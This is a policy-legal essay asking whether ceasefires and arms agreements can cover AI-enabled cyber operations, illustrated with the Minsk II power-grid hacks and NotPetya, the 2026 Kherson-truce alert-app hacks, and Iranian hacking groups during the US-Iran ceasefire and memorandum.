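# Whether ceasefires and arms agreements can cover AI-enabled cyber operations

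## What an agreement needs in order to cover a cyber operation

Ceasefires and arms agreements developed around things observers could see, such as troops, guns and missiles, and few of them mention hacking. Yet armed forces, intelligence agencies and loosely affiliated groups break into computers before, during and after wars, and AI models now do part of that work. Whether an agreement covers these intrusions depends partly on its wording and partly on facts the wording cannot settle: whether anyone notices them, who carried them out, and whether those people answer to a government that signed.

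### Ceasefires, arms agreements and weaker commitments

A ceasefire is an agreement or declaration by parties to a conflict to suspend fighting, usually for a time and often with monitors. No treaty fixes its contents. *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), a handbook from the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), notes that there is no universally accepted definition. It lists what a ceasefire normally includes: a written text, a starting date, a geographical area, the acts that the parties forbid and allow, and some means of monitoring and verification. Monitoring is watching for possible breaches and recording them, without necessarily naming who is to blame. Verification is checking, by agreed means, whether a party is keeping its commitment. *Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes any arrangement in which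 at least one party commits to stop the violence, so a one-sided declaration counts.

The parties to an agreement can forbid almost anything. Liberia's 1993 ceasefire barred the warring sides from attacking each other's positions, importing arms, and using propaganda to incite hostilities. Negotiators could add hacking to such a list, although according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Toward a Digital Ceasefire* (2026), ceasefire talks "have yet to consider" the digital side of war.

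An arms agreement is an agreement between states that limits the possession, transfer or use of a weapon or method of attack. In the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, an early example, states renounced the wartime use of explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession as well as use, and inspectors check that members comply. There is no comparable treaty for hacking. *Unblurring the lines* (Mačák, 2021) reports nearly three decades of proposals for a treaty on how states behave in cyberspace, none of which states had adopted.

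States can also make two weaker kinds of commitment. A confidence-building measure makes states more predictable to each other, for instance through a hotline or a list of officials to call in a crisis, without limiting what they may have or do. A norm is a voluntary, non-binding standard of state behaviour. The most important norms for hacking are the eleven that a UN group of government experts recommended in 2015. Norms and law can forbid the same act, but a breach has different legal consequences. Mačák explains that a state that breaks a legal rule must stop and repair the harm, while a state that departs from a norm has no such duty, though other states may still publicly criticise it.

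### What a cyber operation is for

A cyber operation is unauthorised access to, or disruption of, another party's computers or networks. Its aim may be espionage, which means copying information. PBS's *Shaky ceasefire unlikely to stop cyberattacks from Iran-linked hackers for long* reports that Handala, a pro-Iranian hacking group, claimed to have broken into the personal email account of FBI director Kash Patel. Disruption interrupts a service. During Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, customers of Iran's Bank Sepah could not reach their accounts, withdraw cash or use their cards. Destruction causes lasting damage, as when hackers started a fire at a steel plant in the Iranian province of Khuzestan in 2022.

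Pre-positioning is gaining and keeping hidden access to a network in order to disrupt it later. It is harder to illustrate because a successful case is invisible until someone uses the access. The Bank Sepah outage may be an example. A group called Predatory Sparrow, which has claimed other operations against Iranian infrastructure, claimed responsibility and said it had destroyed the bank's data. Corn (2025), in *Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War*, thinks it highly likely that the group began preparing before the war started on 13 June, because the work was so sophisticated. If so, the hackers were at work before the bank's customers could notice anything.

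The first stage of sabotage can be the same as spying, because an attacker often has to get inside a system and study it before doing any harm there. An engineer who finds an intruder in a power company's network may be unable to tell from the access alone whether the intruder came to gather information or to prepare for later sabotage.

An AI-enabled cyber operation is one in which an AI model does a substantial part of the work, from finding flaws in software to carrying out the intrusion. Asking a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email does not meet this definition, while giving a model a target and letting it find the way in does, and many cases lie in between. The model may run on the computers of a provider that can see how its customers use it, or it may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker seeing how it is used. An operation's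 legal category does not depend on how much the model does or where it runs, because lawyers classify cyber operations mainly by their effects, and the basic rules of war apply to every kind of weapon.

### What a ceasefire suspends when its text is silent

When a ceasefire does not mention hacking, the starting point is the 1907 regulations annexed to the Fourth Hague Convention, which bind all states as customary law. Under Article 36, an armistice suspends "military operations". Lawyers today mostly use "armistice" for a permanent end to hostilities short of a peace treaty, but Just Security's *Is the United States (Still) at War?* (2026) applies Article 36 to what people now call ceasefires.

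Whether hacking counts as a "military operation" under Article 36 depends on the definition. Just Security reads the phrase as hostilities against the adversary. On that reading, a ceasefire forbids one side to hack the other's air defences to shut them down, but probably does not forbid it to keep a hidden foothold in the other's computers that has harmed nobody yet. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, defines military operations more broadly, as movements, manoeuvres and "actions of any sort" that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. An army unit that plants a foothold for use when the fighting resumes seems to fit this definition. But the ICRC wrote it for a commentary on a later treaty, and lawyers use it to decide when a war has ended, not what a truce suspends.

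Mediators' practice gives some support to the narrower reading. The UN handbook warns that parties may exploit a preliminary ceasefire to strengthen their positions, and recommends designing the agreement to limit that risk. This advice would be largely unnecessary if the general words already prohibited every preparation for combat. The word "military" is also a problem on either reading, because in some countries the hackers work for a civilian intelligence agency and in others they have no official employer.

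Geography raises a similar difficulty. A ceasefire may cover a single town or port, but an operator a thousand kilometres away can switch off that port's cranes. If the text only names an area, the parties can argue over whether the operation took place where the operator sits or where the cranes stopped.

Under Article 40, if one party commits a serious violation, the other may denounce the ceasefire and, in urgent cases, resume hostilities at once, but it does not have to do either. In the spring of 2026 the United States and Iran each appeared to have committed serious breaches of their truce, in Just Security's assessment, but the truce stayed in force because neither side denounced it or went back to full-scale war. The American Red Cross's *Ceasefires and IHL* (2025) states that breaking a ceasefire by resuming hostilities is not in itself a violation of international law, though the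 ceasefire's text may set its own penalties. That is hard to reconcile with Article 40, and with the same sheet's description of a ceasefire as binding. Either way, it is mainly up to the injured party how to respond. The limit to serious violations matters for hacking because much of it is petty, such as defacing a website, and would be a poor reason to restart a war.

### Attacks, and why espionage usually falls outside

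Lawyers have a much better developed test for a neighbouring question, which is when a cyber operation counts as an "attack". The term comes from Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. It decides which operations must obey the full rules on sparing civilians. (It is not the "armed attack" of the UN Charter, which gives a state the right to defend itself by force.)

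The usual reference for hacking is the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding statement by a group of legal experts. A cyber defence centre in Tallinn hosted the project, partly in response to a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007 (Jensen 2018, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*). Under the manual's test, a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Indirect harm also counts, such as the foreseeable deaths of intensive care patients after hackers cut the power to a district.

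States disagree about whether an operation that breaks nothing physical counts as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found 24 states that had mentioned the notion of attack in their published legal positions. Six take a restrictive view and require something like physical harm. Twelve take an expansive view and accept, in varying terms, that disabling a system can be enough. The other six are undecided. Most governments have not yet expressed a position.

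CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* collects states' positions on what counts as an attack, and they differ widely. Israel says loss of function alone is not enough, though cutting the electricity at a military airfield may be an attack if an aircraft could reasonably be expected to crash as a result. France considers an operation an attack if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily, and the other side has to act to restore it. Costa Rica counts ransomware, which locks a victim's files, as an attack.

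Without physical damage, the Bank Sepah outage would not count as an attack under Israel's view. It would under Costa Rica's, and under France's if the bank had to repair its systems. The claim that the hackers destroyed data raises a second dispute, over whether data is an "object" that can be damaged. Biggio and Kastelic found only eleven states with a position on this: seven say data is an object, two say it is not, and two want further study.

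Espionage is the easier case because even France, Germany and Costa Rica, which take an expansive view of what counts as an attack, agree that gathering information or copying data is not one. No treaty bans spying. In a 2020 speech reproduced in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, the US Defense Department's general counsel cited this, along with states' constant spying, to argue that international law does not prohibit espionage as such. Most countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law. But most of the Tallinn experts thought that an operation that is unlawful for another reason remains unlawful when its purpose is to spy.

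An operation can be military without being an attack. France describes most of its wartime cyber operations, including information-gathering, as military operations that fall short of an attack, and it accepts that the general rules of war govern them. One could therefore argue that Article 36 suspends military spying along with other military operations. I doubt many governments would accept that argument.

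Each side in a truce relies on intelligence to check that the other is keeping it. An army that stopped gathering intelligence would have to trust its enemy to comply.

The laws of war, including their test for what counts as an attack, apply only in an armed conflict. Two states at peace that want to restrain each other's hacking cannot rely on that test by default, so they have to define in their agreement which operations it covers.

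### Four conditions

An agreement covers an act in practice only if four conditions hold. The text must apply to the conduct (scope), and someone must notice the breach (detection). Someone must also establish who carried out the operation and which state, if any, directed it, in time for the answer to matter (attribution). Finally, the party that signed must control whoever carried out the operation (control). Control is often in doubt where a state relies on a proxy, a group outside the government that acts for it or in its interest.

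A missile launch usually meets all four conditions. In early May 2026, during the truce between the United States and Iran, the US military reported that Iranian forces had fired missiles and drones, and sent small boats, at three American warships in the Strait of Hormuz. Firing on a warship is plainly a hostile act, so it fell within the truce's scope. The crews knew they were under fire. The Americans traced the launches well enough to strike the launch sites, and the forces that fired belonged to the Iranian state. The truce survived because meeting the conditions establishes a breach but leaves the injured side to decide how to respond.

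Suppose the Bank Sepah operation had come a few weeks later, after Israel and Iran had stopped shooting. Whether it fell within the ceasefire's scope would depend on whose legal view one took, and under Israel's own view it would be hard to call the outage an attack. Detection would be easy on the day, with cards failing across the country and the hackers, Predatory Sparrow, boasting on X, but detecting the preparation beforehand would not be. Attribution would be difficult. Predatory Sparrow has at times claimed to be Iranian. Many analysts consider it pro-Israeli and suspect the Israeli government helps or even directs it, but Corn calls the evidence inconclusive at best.

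Iran would also have been unable to prove that Israel controlled hackers it could not identify. When international courts decide whether a war is between states, they treat an armed group's fighting as a state's own if the state has "overall control" of the group. Money and equipment are not enough, and the state must also help to coordinate or plan the group's military activity. Iran would have had to prove something similar about the hackers, and Israel could have replied that it had kept the ceasefire.

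## Ukraine: hacking under the Minsk agreements and later truces

Ukraine has experienced the kind of situation described hypothetically in the Bank Sepah example. A ceasefire was nominally in force in the east of the country from February 2015 to February 2022. During that time, hackers twice cut off part of Ukraine's electricity, and in 2017 they released NotPetya, the malware used in what the White House later called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

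### What Minsk II banned and who watched it

Negotiators in Minsk signed the thirteen-point package known as Minsk II on 12 February 2015, after an earlier truce between Ukraine and Russian-backed separatists had collapsed. The first point was an immediate ceasefire in "certain areas" of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. The second required both sides to pull back their heavy weapons to create a buffer zone, at least 50 kilometres wide for artillery and up to 140 for the largest rocket systems. Later points covered prisoners, local elections, pensions and the withdrawal of foreign fighters, but none of the thirteen dealt with hacking.

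The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that includes both Russia and Ukraine, was responsible for monitoring and verification. Its unarmed civilian monitors counted explosions, flew drones over the front and checked whether the parties had put their guns where they had promised. In 2017 alone they recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations. On paper they could also have investigated hacking, because their mandate predated Minsk II, covered the whole country and included establishing the facts of particular incidents. They had teams in Ivano-Frankivsk and Chernivtsi, two western cities whose power companies hackers would soon break into. But the mission was staffed and equipped to monitor conventional weapons. Working out who has been inside a power company's network requires people with different skills, and the company has to give them access.

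It was also unclear whom the agreement bound. Russia's ambassador to Ukraine signed it, as did two separatist leaders, but none of its points named Russia. Moscow insisted that it was a mediator rather than a party to the conflict and had nothing to implement.

### The power cuts and NotPetya

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional power companies and opened the circuit breakers at one substation after another. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The intruders also wiped some of the companies' computers and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not report the outage. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand to restore power. American investigators concluded that the intruders had got in through infected email attachments at least six months earlier. The intruders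 kept this pre-positioned access while the ceasefire was in force.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, hackers disconnected a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the capital's electricity for roughly an hour. The malware, which security researchers named Industroyer, could send commands to the breakers itself, whereas people had operated them by remote control in 2015.

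NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program, and it spread from there through company networks worldwide, including those of the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back. An American government estimate put the damage at more than ten billion dollars.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the first power cut within days, and in January 2016 a private security company linked it to the hacking group Sandworm. Western governments took far longer to officially blame Russia. Britain and the United States attributed NotPetya to the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after it struck. Britain attributed both power cuts to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in February 2020, and that October American prosecutors charged six GRU officers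 over the power cuts and NotPetya. Russia denied involvement.

The power cuts arguably breached Minsk II. The GRU is part of Russia's armed forces, so its operations are military, and switching off an enemy's electricity is much closer to hostilities than spying is. But Article 37 of the 1907 Hague regulations distinguishes a general armistice, which suspends military operations everywhere, from a local one, which suspends them only within a fixed radius. Minsk II's ceasefire applied to parts of two eastern regions, and Ivano-Frankivsk is on the other side of the country. Still, a Russian missile landing on Ivano-Frankivsk in 2015 would have caused an international crisis, whatever areas the agreement named. The drafters had no reason to forbid such a strike, because nobody was fighting there.

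In practice, governments treated hacking as separate from the ceasefire. President Petro Poroshenko said in December 2016 that Russia was waging a cyberwar against Ukraine, but his government does not appear to have pursued the power cuts as ceasefire violations. The European Union's behaviour is better evidence, because it already had a way to penalise breaches of Minsk II. From March 2015 it tied its economic sanctions on Russia to the agreement's full implementation, and it kept renewing them because Russia had not complied. But when it punished the GRU's hackers for the power cuts and NotPetya in July 2020, it used a separate sanctions list it had created for cyberattacks.

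That same month negotiators tightened the ceasefire and banned "reconnaissance and sabotage" operations. In context, the phrase meant patrols slipping across the front line, though it would also fit the GRU's operations against the power grid.

### The 2022 talks

Vladimir Putin declared on 22 February 2022 that the Minsk agreements no longer existed, and two days later Russia invaded. During the peace talks that followed, Russia made the most prominent public complaint about hacking. Ukraine's digital minister had called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", which coordinated attacks on Russian websites over Telegram. On 29 March, the day the negotiators met in Istanbul, Russia's foreign ministry accused the United States of leading a campaign of "cyber aggression" with hundreds of thousands of attacks a day. The ministry directed the accusation more at Washington than at Kyiv, and threatened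 those responsible with serious consequences.

By mid-April the delegations had a draft treaty under which Ukraine would become neutral and a group of states, including Russia, would guarantee its security. The guarantee covered an armed attack on Ukraine, and most hacking falls well below that threshold. For less serious incidents, the draft had articles on consultation and a hotline. These confidence-building measures would have let Ukraine raise an incident such as a power cut, but would not have obliged the other side to admit anything or stop it. The delegations never finished the treaty.

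### The truces of 2025 and the disputed pause of 2026

The next truces were shorter and narrower. In a call with Donald Trump on 18 March 2025, Putin agreed to a thirty-day pause in strikes on energy targets. The White House announced an "energy and infrastructure ceasefire", while the Kremlin spoke only of energy infrastructure. Five days after the call, hackers took down the online ticket sales of Ukraine's state railway for about four days. The trains kept running, and passengers queued for tickets at station counters.

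On the American wording a railway might have had protection. On the Russian wording it had none, and the Kremlin soon published a list of protected sites, such as refineries, pipelines, power stations and dams, that left railways out. Even the sites on the list were safe only from "strikes". States that cannot agree on whether disabling a system is an "attack" would hardly agree on whether hacking a substation is a strike. At the end of March the Moscow metro's website displayed a notice from the Ukrainian railway, apparently as revenge. (The pause in American cyber operations against Russia that newspapers reported around this time was no part of the truce.)

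On 25 March 2025 the White House announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to eliminate the use of force in the Black Sea and to stop using merchant ships for military purposes. Russia made the deal conditional on sanctions relief and it did not take effect, so the question of whether "force" included hacking a port never arose. Putin then declared two holiday truces, thirty hours at Easter and three days around 9 May. President Volodymyr Zelensky accused Russia of breaking the Easter truce nearly 3,000 times. His tally covered assaults, shelling and drones but had no category for hacking.

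In October 2026 the two sides disagreed about whether a pause existed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukraine had agreed to stop attacking Russian oil refineries until after the American midterm elections. Ukrainian officials denied this, according to *Ukraine never agreed to pause strikes on Russian refineries, sources confirm* (Rushton, 2026). A party could certainly deny in the same way that it had promised to stop hacking refineries.

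### The Kherson truce and the alert apps

The longest truce of the war began on 27 October 2026 and lasted less than six days. Melania Trump, the American first lady, helped broker it so that aid could reach Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town in the Kherson region where some 2,000 people remained, short of food, medicine and clean water. Russia's military promised to stop shelling towards Kherson from 4 a.m. Moscow time and to let the aid convoy through safely, according to Pedler (2026) in *Ukraine vows to honor Melania Trump ceasefire as it comes into force*. The ceasefire zone soon grew beyond the town to protect the convoys, according to Murdoch (2026) in *Oleshky ceasefire expands beyond occupied town as truce holds without reported violations*.

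The war continued everywhere else. On the truce's last day, Russian strikes on the power system caused outages in Kyiv and other places, and Ukrainian media reported an attack on one of Russia's largest refineries, according to The Straits Times' *Longest truce of Ukraine war ends in Kherson* (2026).

That evening Air Alert, a phone app that warns Ukrainians of incoming missiles and drones, began sending false alarms. It had 6.6 million active users at the start of the year. *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes warnings of radiation, a chemical threat and street fighting in Kyiv, some in the voice the app uses for real emergencies. A message in Russian warned of a strike with the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads.

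The truce ended within minutes of the false alerts, so whether it was still in force depends on the exact times. Meduza's *Ukraine says ceasefire in Oleshky will last until November 1* (2026) reports that David Arakhamia, a Ukrainian negotiator, had announced that it would last until 10:59 p.m. on 1 November. He did not give a time zone but probably meant Kyiv time, because 10:59 p.m. in Kyiv is 11:59 p.m. in Moscow, which matches the midnight expiry that the Associated Press reported in Gatopoulos (2026), *Ukraine and Russia report fake emergency alerts after cyberattack targets apps*. The times of the false alerts come mostly from a Ukrainian news digest, h.ua's *Додаток «Повітряна тривога» ймовірно зламали* (2026). The broadcaster TSN had *У Києві прийшли сповіщення про ядерну загрозу та вуличні бої* (2026) online at 10:55 p.m., so the alerts cannot have started much later than the times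 in the digest.

| Kyiv time, 1 November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:47 | First false alerts appear in Kyiv |
| 22:48 | A message in Russian announces a nuclear alert and an Oreshnik launch |
| 22:55 | TSN publishes its story |
| 22:59 | The truce ends, if Arakhamia meant Kyiv time |
| 23:02 | Ukraine's air force warns of a probable hack |
| 23:10 | The app no longer works properly |

The false alerts therefore probably began twelve minutes before the truce ended. If the truce ran until midnight in Kyiv, they began more than an hour before it ended. They came after the truce only if Arakhamia meant Moscow time, and in that case it would not have expired at midnight in either capital, contrary to reports. The headline of AFP's *Cyber Attacks Hit Russia, Ukraine After Truce Ends* (2026) puts the attacks after the truce, perhaps because the air force's warning came three minutes after it expired.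 The break-in must have come before the alerts. Hackers broke into the Russian emergencies ministry's app some hours after the alerts, when the truce was over on any reading.

Ukraine's air force blamed "enemy influence" in its first message about the erroneous alerts, quoted in The Straits Times' *Ukrainian air force says public air raid alert app sent erroneous alerts* (2026). The app's developers mentioned only unauthorised people. On 4 November Ivan Slychko, an official at Ukraine's state Center for Countering Disinformation, said the aim had been to sow distrust and a feeling of insecurity. *В ЦПД пояснили, навіщо хакери зламали додаток "Повітряна тривога"* (Чиренко, 2026), which reports his remarks, describes the hackers as Russian but offers no evidence.

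Better evidence comes from the hackers themselves. One of the false messages linked to the Telegram channel of Hitcore Corp, a previously unknown group. Hitcore claimed responsibility to Mash, a Russian Telegram channel with links to the security services, but Gatopoulos notes that nobody could independently verify the claim. Lenta.ru's *Российские хакеры при помощи флирта взломали приложение воздушных тревог на Украине* (2026), a Russian news report, calls the group Russian and says the hackers flirted with an administrator and tricked the person into downloading a malicious file onto a work computer.

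Two days later the developers reported that the intruders had compromised the duty operator's workstation and reached only the control panel from which staff send alerts, according to 24 Канал's *Розробники "Повітряної тривоги" дали розлогий коментар про злам застосунка* (2026). The two accounts are consistent, and Hitcore's came first, which is some reason to believe the group was involved. But Hitcore could have guessed, since tricking an employee is one of the most common ways into any network. Even if Hitcore did it, nothing published so far shows that the Russian state told it to. The wording of the alerts is little help either, since some were in English with spelling mistakes and others in a mix of Russian and Ukrainian, and many people on both sides could have written them.

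The evidence about the Russian app is stronger in one way, because a group called DC8044 claimed the operation and published technical details of how it got in. DC8044 describes itself as an independent hacking community based in Kyiv. Its false warnings told Russians that nuclear warheads were on their way and that they should stock up on food and take shelter in basements. Russia's emergencies ministry admitted the hack but blamed nobody, even though DC8044 had already claimed it.

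Neither operation did much visible harm. Ukraine's sirens and other alert systems kept working, the military was unaffected because it uses separate systems, and the app's developers restored the main services within two hours. But Antoniuk writes that Ukrainian authorities were expecting another large Russian strike in the coming days, and with the app down, some people might have missed a real warning. Foreseeable deaths from missed warnings would count under the Tallinn Manual's test for an attack, even though the hackers damaged nothing.

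The manual also prohibits cyberattacks, and threats of them, whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. Its experts thought a false message about a deadly epidemic would not break that rule, because it is neither an attack nor a threat of one. A false warning of an incoming enemy missile is harder to classify, and looks more like a threat if the enemy sent it.

No official on either side seems to have called the hacks a breach of the truce. On the afternoon of 2 November, with both apps already hacked, Russia's human rights commissioner said that the truce had ended without any reported violations, according to The Moscow Times' *Oleshky Ceasefire and Aid Operation End Without Any Violations, Lantratova Says* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff accused Russia that day of using the calm to rotate soldiers, improve its positions and bring up ammunition, as Rushton (2026) reports in *Russia exploits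 ceasefire to mask military movements, General Staff says*. A Ukrainian officer made a similar complaint to AFP about Russian surveillance drones.

### What a clause on hacking would have changed

The Kherson truce was local in the sense of Article 37, and this time there was real fighting outside the zone. Russia could bomb Kyiv without breaking the truce, so it would be strange if a false alarm on a phone in Kyiv did. The published terms concerned shelling, convoys and evacuation, not false alarms. This would also answer a lawyer for Ukraine who argued that the truce applied because the app's threat map turned red over the whole country, including Kherson.

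Scope was the weak point in all these cases, and it is the condition that negotiators can change most easily. If Minsk II had included a fourteenth point forbidding hacking of the power supply anywhere in Ukraine, the violation on 23 December 2015 would have been easy to detect, because 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers' six months of hidden access before the attack would still have gone unnoticed.

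Attribution would have been harder. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but Ukraine was a party to the conflict, and the OSCE, which includes Russia, decides by consensus. No Western government publicly backed Ukraine's accusation about that power cut for more than four years. Part of the delay was probably due to a lack of political will. When attackers overwhelmed the websites of Ukrainian banks in February 2022, the United States, which was then warning the world that Russia was about to invade, blamed the GRU within three days.

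The GRU answers to the Russian state, so the condition that a party control its hackers should have been easy to meet. But Russia said that Minsk II did not bind it. A clause on hacking would have given Ukraine clearer grounds for complaint, but it probably would not have reduced the number of power cuts.

In the Kherson truce, the same clause would have been hard to apply because of doubts about who the hackers were. To hold Russia responsible, Ukraine would have had to show that it directed a group unknown before that night. Russia would have had the same problem with DC8044, although it could at least have demanded that Ukraine restrain hackers who say they work from Kyiv. The truce was also short, and had expired three days before the developers published their findings on 4 November.

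There is a case for leaving hacking out of a truce like this one. Under a general ban on hacking, a few volunteers with a malicious file could have given either army an excuse to resume shelling while civilians were still on the road out of Oleshky. That risk is worst in a short humanitarian truce, where the parties have agreed on very little and have no procedure for settling disputes. The negotiators could have reduced it with a narrower clause that forbade interference with the evacuation by any means. This would have protected the convoy's communications and the hospitals receiving evacuees without making every prank on a phone app a reason to resume firing.

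## Iran, Israel and Gaza: what hackers did when the bombing stopped

After the Kherson truce, investigators had to work out who the hackers were, but the groups that hacked on Iran's side in 2026 announced what they were doing. Iran, the United States and Israel accepted a ceasefire that April. Within a day, two of the best-known groups had posted their plans on Telegram, and only one of them planned to hold back.

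### The April ceasefire and its wording

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 7 April, Washington time, Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire, which Donald Trump later extended indefinitely. The parties published no common text. The United States had proposed fifteen points and Iran ten, but neither government released an official version, according to Arab News' *What do we know about the Iran/US ceasefire*. The public terms come mostly from social media posts, several of which appear in The Express Tribune's *US, Iran agree to Pakistan-brokered two-week ceasefire* (2026).

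Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced "an immediate ceasefire everywhere including Lebanon and elsewhere". Trump promised to suspend strikes on Iran for two weeks if it opened the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that if attacks on Iran stopped, "our Powerful Armed Forces will cease their defensive operations". Reuters' *What the US, Iran, Israel and Pakistan have said about the ceasefire* (2026) sets out the parties' accounts, which conflict over Lebanon, uranium enrichment and control of the strait, and do not mention hacking.

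The three announcements would apply to hackers differently. Sharif's is the broadest, but whether a bare promise of a "ceasefire" covers hacking depends on Article 36 of the Hague regulations and the dispute over what counts as a military operation. Trump's covers only strikes, as the 2025 energy truce in Ukraine did. Whether Araghchi's covers hackers depends on who they work for, because the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) is part of Iran's armed forces and the Ministry of Intelligence is a civilian body. Read literally, his announcement commits Iran to stopping the IRGC's hackers but not the ministry's.

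### What the groups did next

American officials link the group CyberAv3ngers to the IRGC and Handala to the intelligence ministry. Under Araghchi's wording, only CyberAv3ngers of the two had to stop, but it continued while Handala stopped.

In March Handala had wiped computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. On 8 April, according to *One Iran hacking group was told to pause ‘overt’ attacks* (Johnson, 2026), it announced that it had "currently postponed overt confrontation" with the United States on the orders of the "highest leadership". It said it would carry on against Israel "at full force" and that the cyber war "will not end with any military ceasefire". The promise to the United States covered only "overt" attacks, such as wiping a company's computers and boasting about it, so Handala could still quietly copy a company's files or keep a way back into its network.

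On the evening of the announcement, CyberAv3ngers posted that it had tampered with alert sirens in Israel. It published pictures of what looked like industrial control screens and claimed that one of its people had access to American electrical and telecommunications sites. These were only claims, and a picture of a control screen does not show that the person who took it could have switched anything off.

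Russian hackers joined in. Killnet called for support for its "friends in Iran", and another group claimed to have taken down an Israeli website. Russia was not a party to the ceasefire, so none of the parties could have promised anything on the hackers' behalf. Iraq's Islamic Resistance, an alliance of pro-Iranian militias, was not a party either, yet it announced that it would suspend its operations across the region for two weeks. Militias can expect air strikes if they keep firing, but a Russian volunteer who floods an Israeli website with traffic faces no comparable risk.

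Hours before the ceasefire, American agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and switches. The agencies reported disruptions in several sectors, including water and energy. Their warning is better evidence than a Telegram post, but it only covers the period before the truce. The hackers may well have kept their access afterward, since an intruder who was inside a water plant's controllers on Tuesday afternoon could still be there on Wednesday without having done anything new.

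Some experts expected hacking to rise. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told the Associated Press, in the story PBS carried, that a lull would free hackers to turn from targets in the region to American companies. *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, published during the war by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Iranian hackers had been quieter than expected, probably because air strikes and an internet blackout had damaged their networks. A ceasefire gives them time to repair those networks. A change in the amount of hacking after a truce therefore doesn't by itself show whether a government is keeping its word, since a rise may reflect restored capacity and a fall may reflect bomb damage.

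### The June memorandum

Two months later, on 17 June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a fourteen-paragraph memorandum. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) closely matches the version an American official read to reporters, which appears in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). The memorandum covers shipping, sanctions, uranium, frozen funds and a reconstruction plan worth at least 300 billion dollars, but does not mention hacking.

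Two paragraphs might cover hacking anyway. In the first, the parties ended "military operations on all fronts" and promised not to start any against each other. That is stronger than a truce because it is permanent, but it relies on the same phrase, "military operations", as the 1907 regulations. In the second, they promised to respect each other's sovereignty and not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. The second is more useful to a victim of hacking because it does not contain the word "military", so it applies equally to an intelligence ministry.

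How much it forbids depends on whether hacking into a country's computers violates its sovereignty. France considers that any unauthorised intrusion into its systems by another state may do so. Britain holds that sovereignty is a general principle that does not by itself prohibit hacking. The US Defense Department's general counsel took a position close to Britain's in his 2020 speech. If Iran had broken into an American water company's computers after 17 June without causing any damage, the United States would have had trouble claiming a breach of sovereignty, because its own military lawyers do not think sovereignty alone prohibits hacking.

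The parties also agreed to set up an "executive mechanism" to monitor the memorandum but did not settle who would run it or what it would examine. The five current and two former American officials quoted in Defense One's *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* (2026) did not expect hacking to stop. One called it an accepted part of normal business, and another saw "no chance" of Iran slowing down. Meredith Burkart, a former head of cyber policy at the FBI, noted that Iranian hackers had been spying on American targets and pre-positioning themselves in some of them for fifteen years. She expected this to continue unless the deal specifically covered cyber operations.

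Days before the signing, the California Water Service was investigating a claim that Iranian hackers had broken into its systems. Dataminr, a company that tracks online threats, concluded that the hackers might have reached a database of customer bills. The utility knew of no disruption to its water supply. The April ceasefire was still in force, but the incident is a poor test of it, because copying bills is espionage or petty crime. The reports also do not name the group, so they do not show whether Handala had broken its own pause.

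The memorandum failed because of a dispute over attacks on ships. About two weeks after the deal, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). In early July Trump declared the truce over, and American forces struck more than 170 military targets (The Week, *Strait of Hormuz standoff*, 2026).

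Handala soon resumed its public threats against the United States. On 23 July it warned that it would keep targeting American industrial control systems, according to *Handala warns of expanded cyber campaign against US critical infrastructure* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV. In November it sent bomb threats to American jails through the tablets that inmates use to talk to their families. In early December it published family photographs of the Israeli politician Gadi Eisenkot and threatened his daughter, according to Inquisitr's *Iran-linked hackers threaten Gadi Eisenkot's daughter, leak family photos* (2026), which cites the newspaper Haaretz.

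By then there was no working truce for these operations to break. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war. The American naval blockade was also in place.

### Two earlier lulls

The ceasefire of 24 June 2025, which ended the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, seemed quieter. Six days after it took effect, four American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, said they had seen no sign of a coordinated Iranian hacking campaign in the United States, but that Iranian hackers might still act despite the ceasefire. Nozomi Networks counted 28 attacks by known Iranian groups in May and June, up from 12 in the previous two months. These findings are compatible, because attacks by several groups need not be a coordinated campaign. Most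 of May and June also came before the ceasefire, so the count is little help in judging what hackers did after it.

The quiet in Israel did not last. In December 2025, two months before the ceasefire ended, Handala published material from the Telegram account of Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister, who acknowledged that someone had got into the account.

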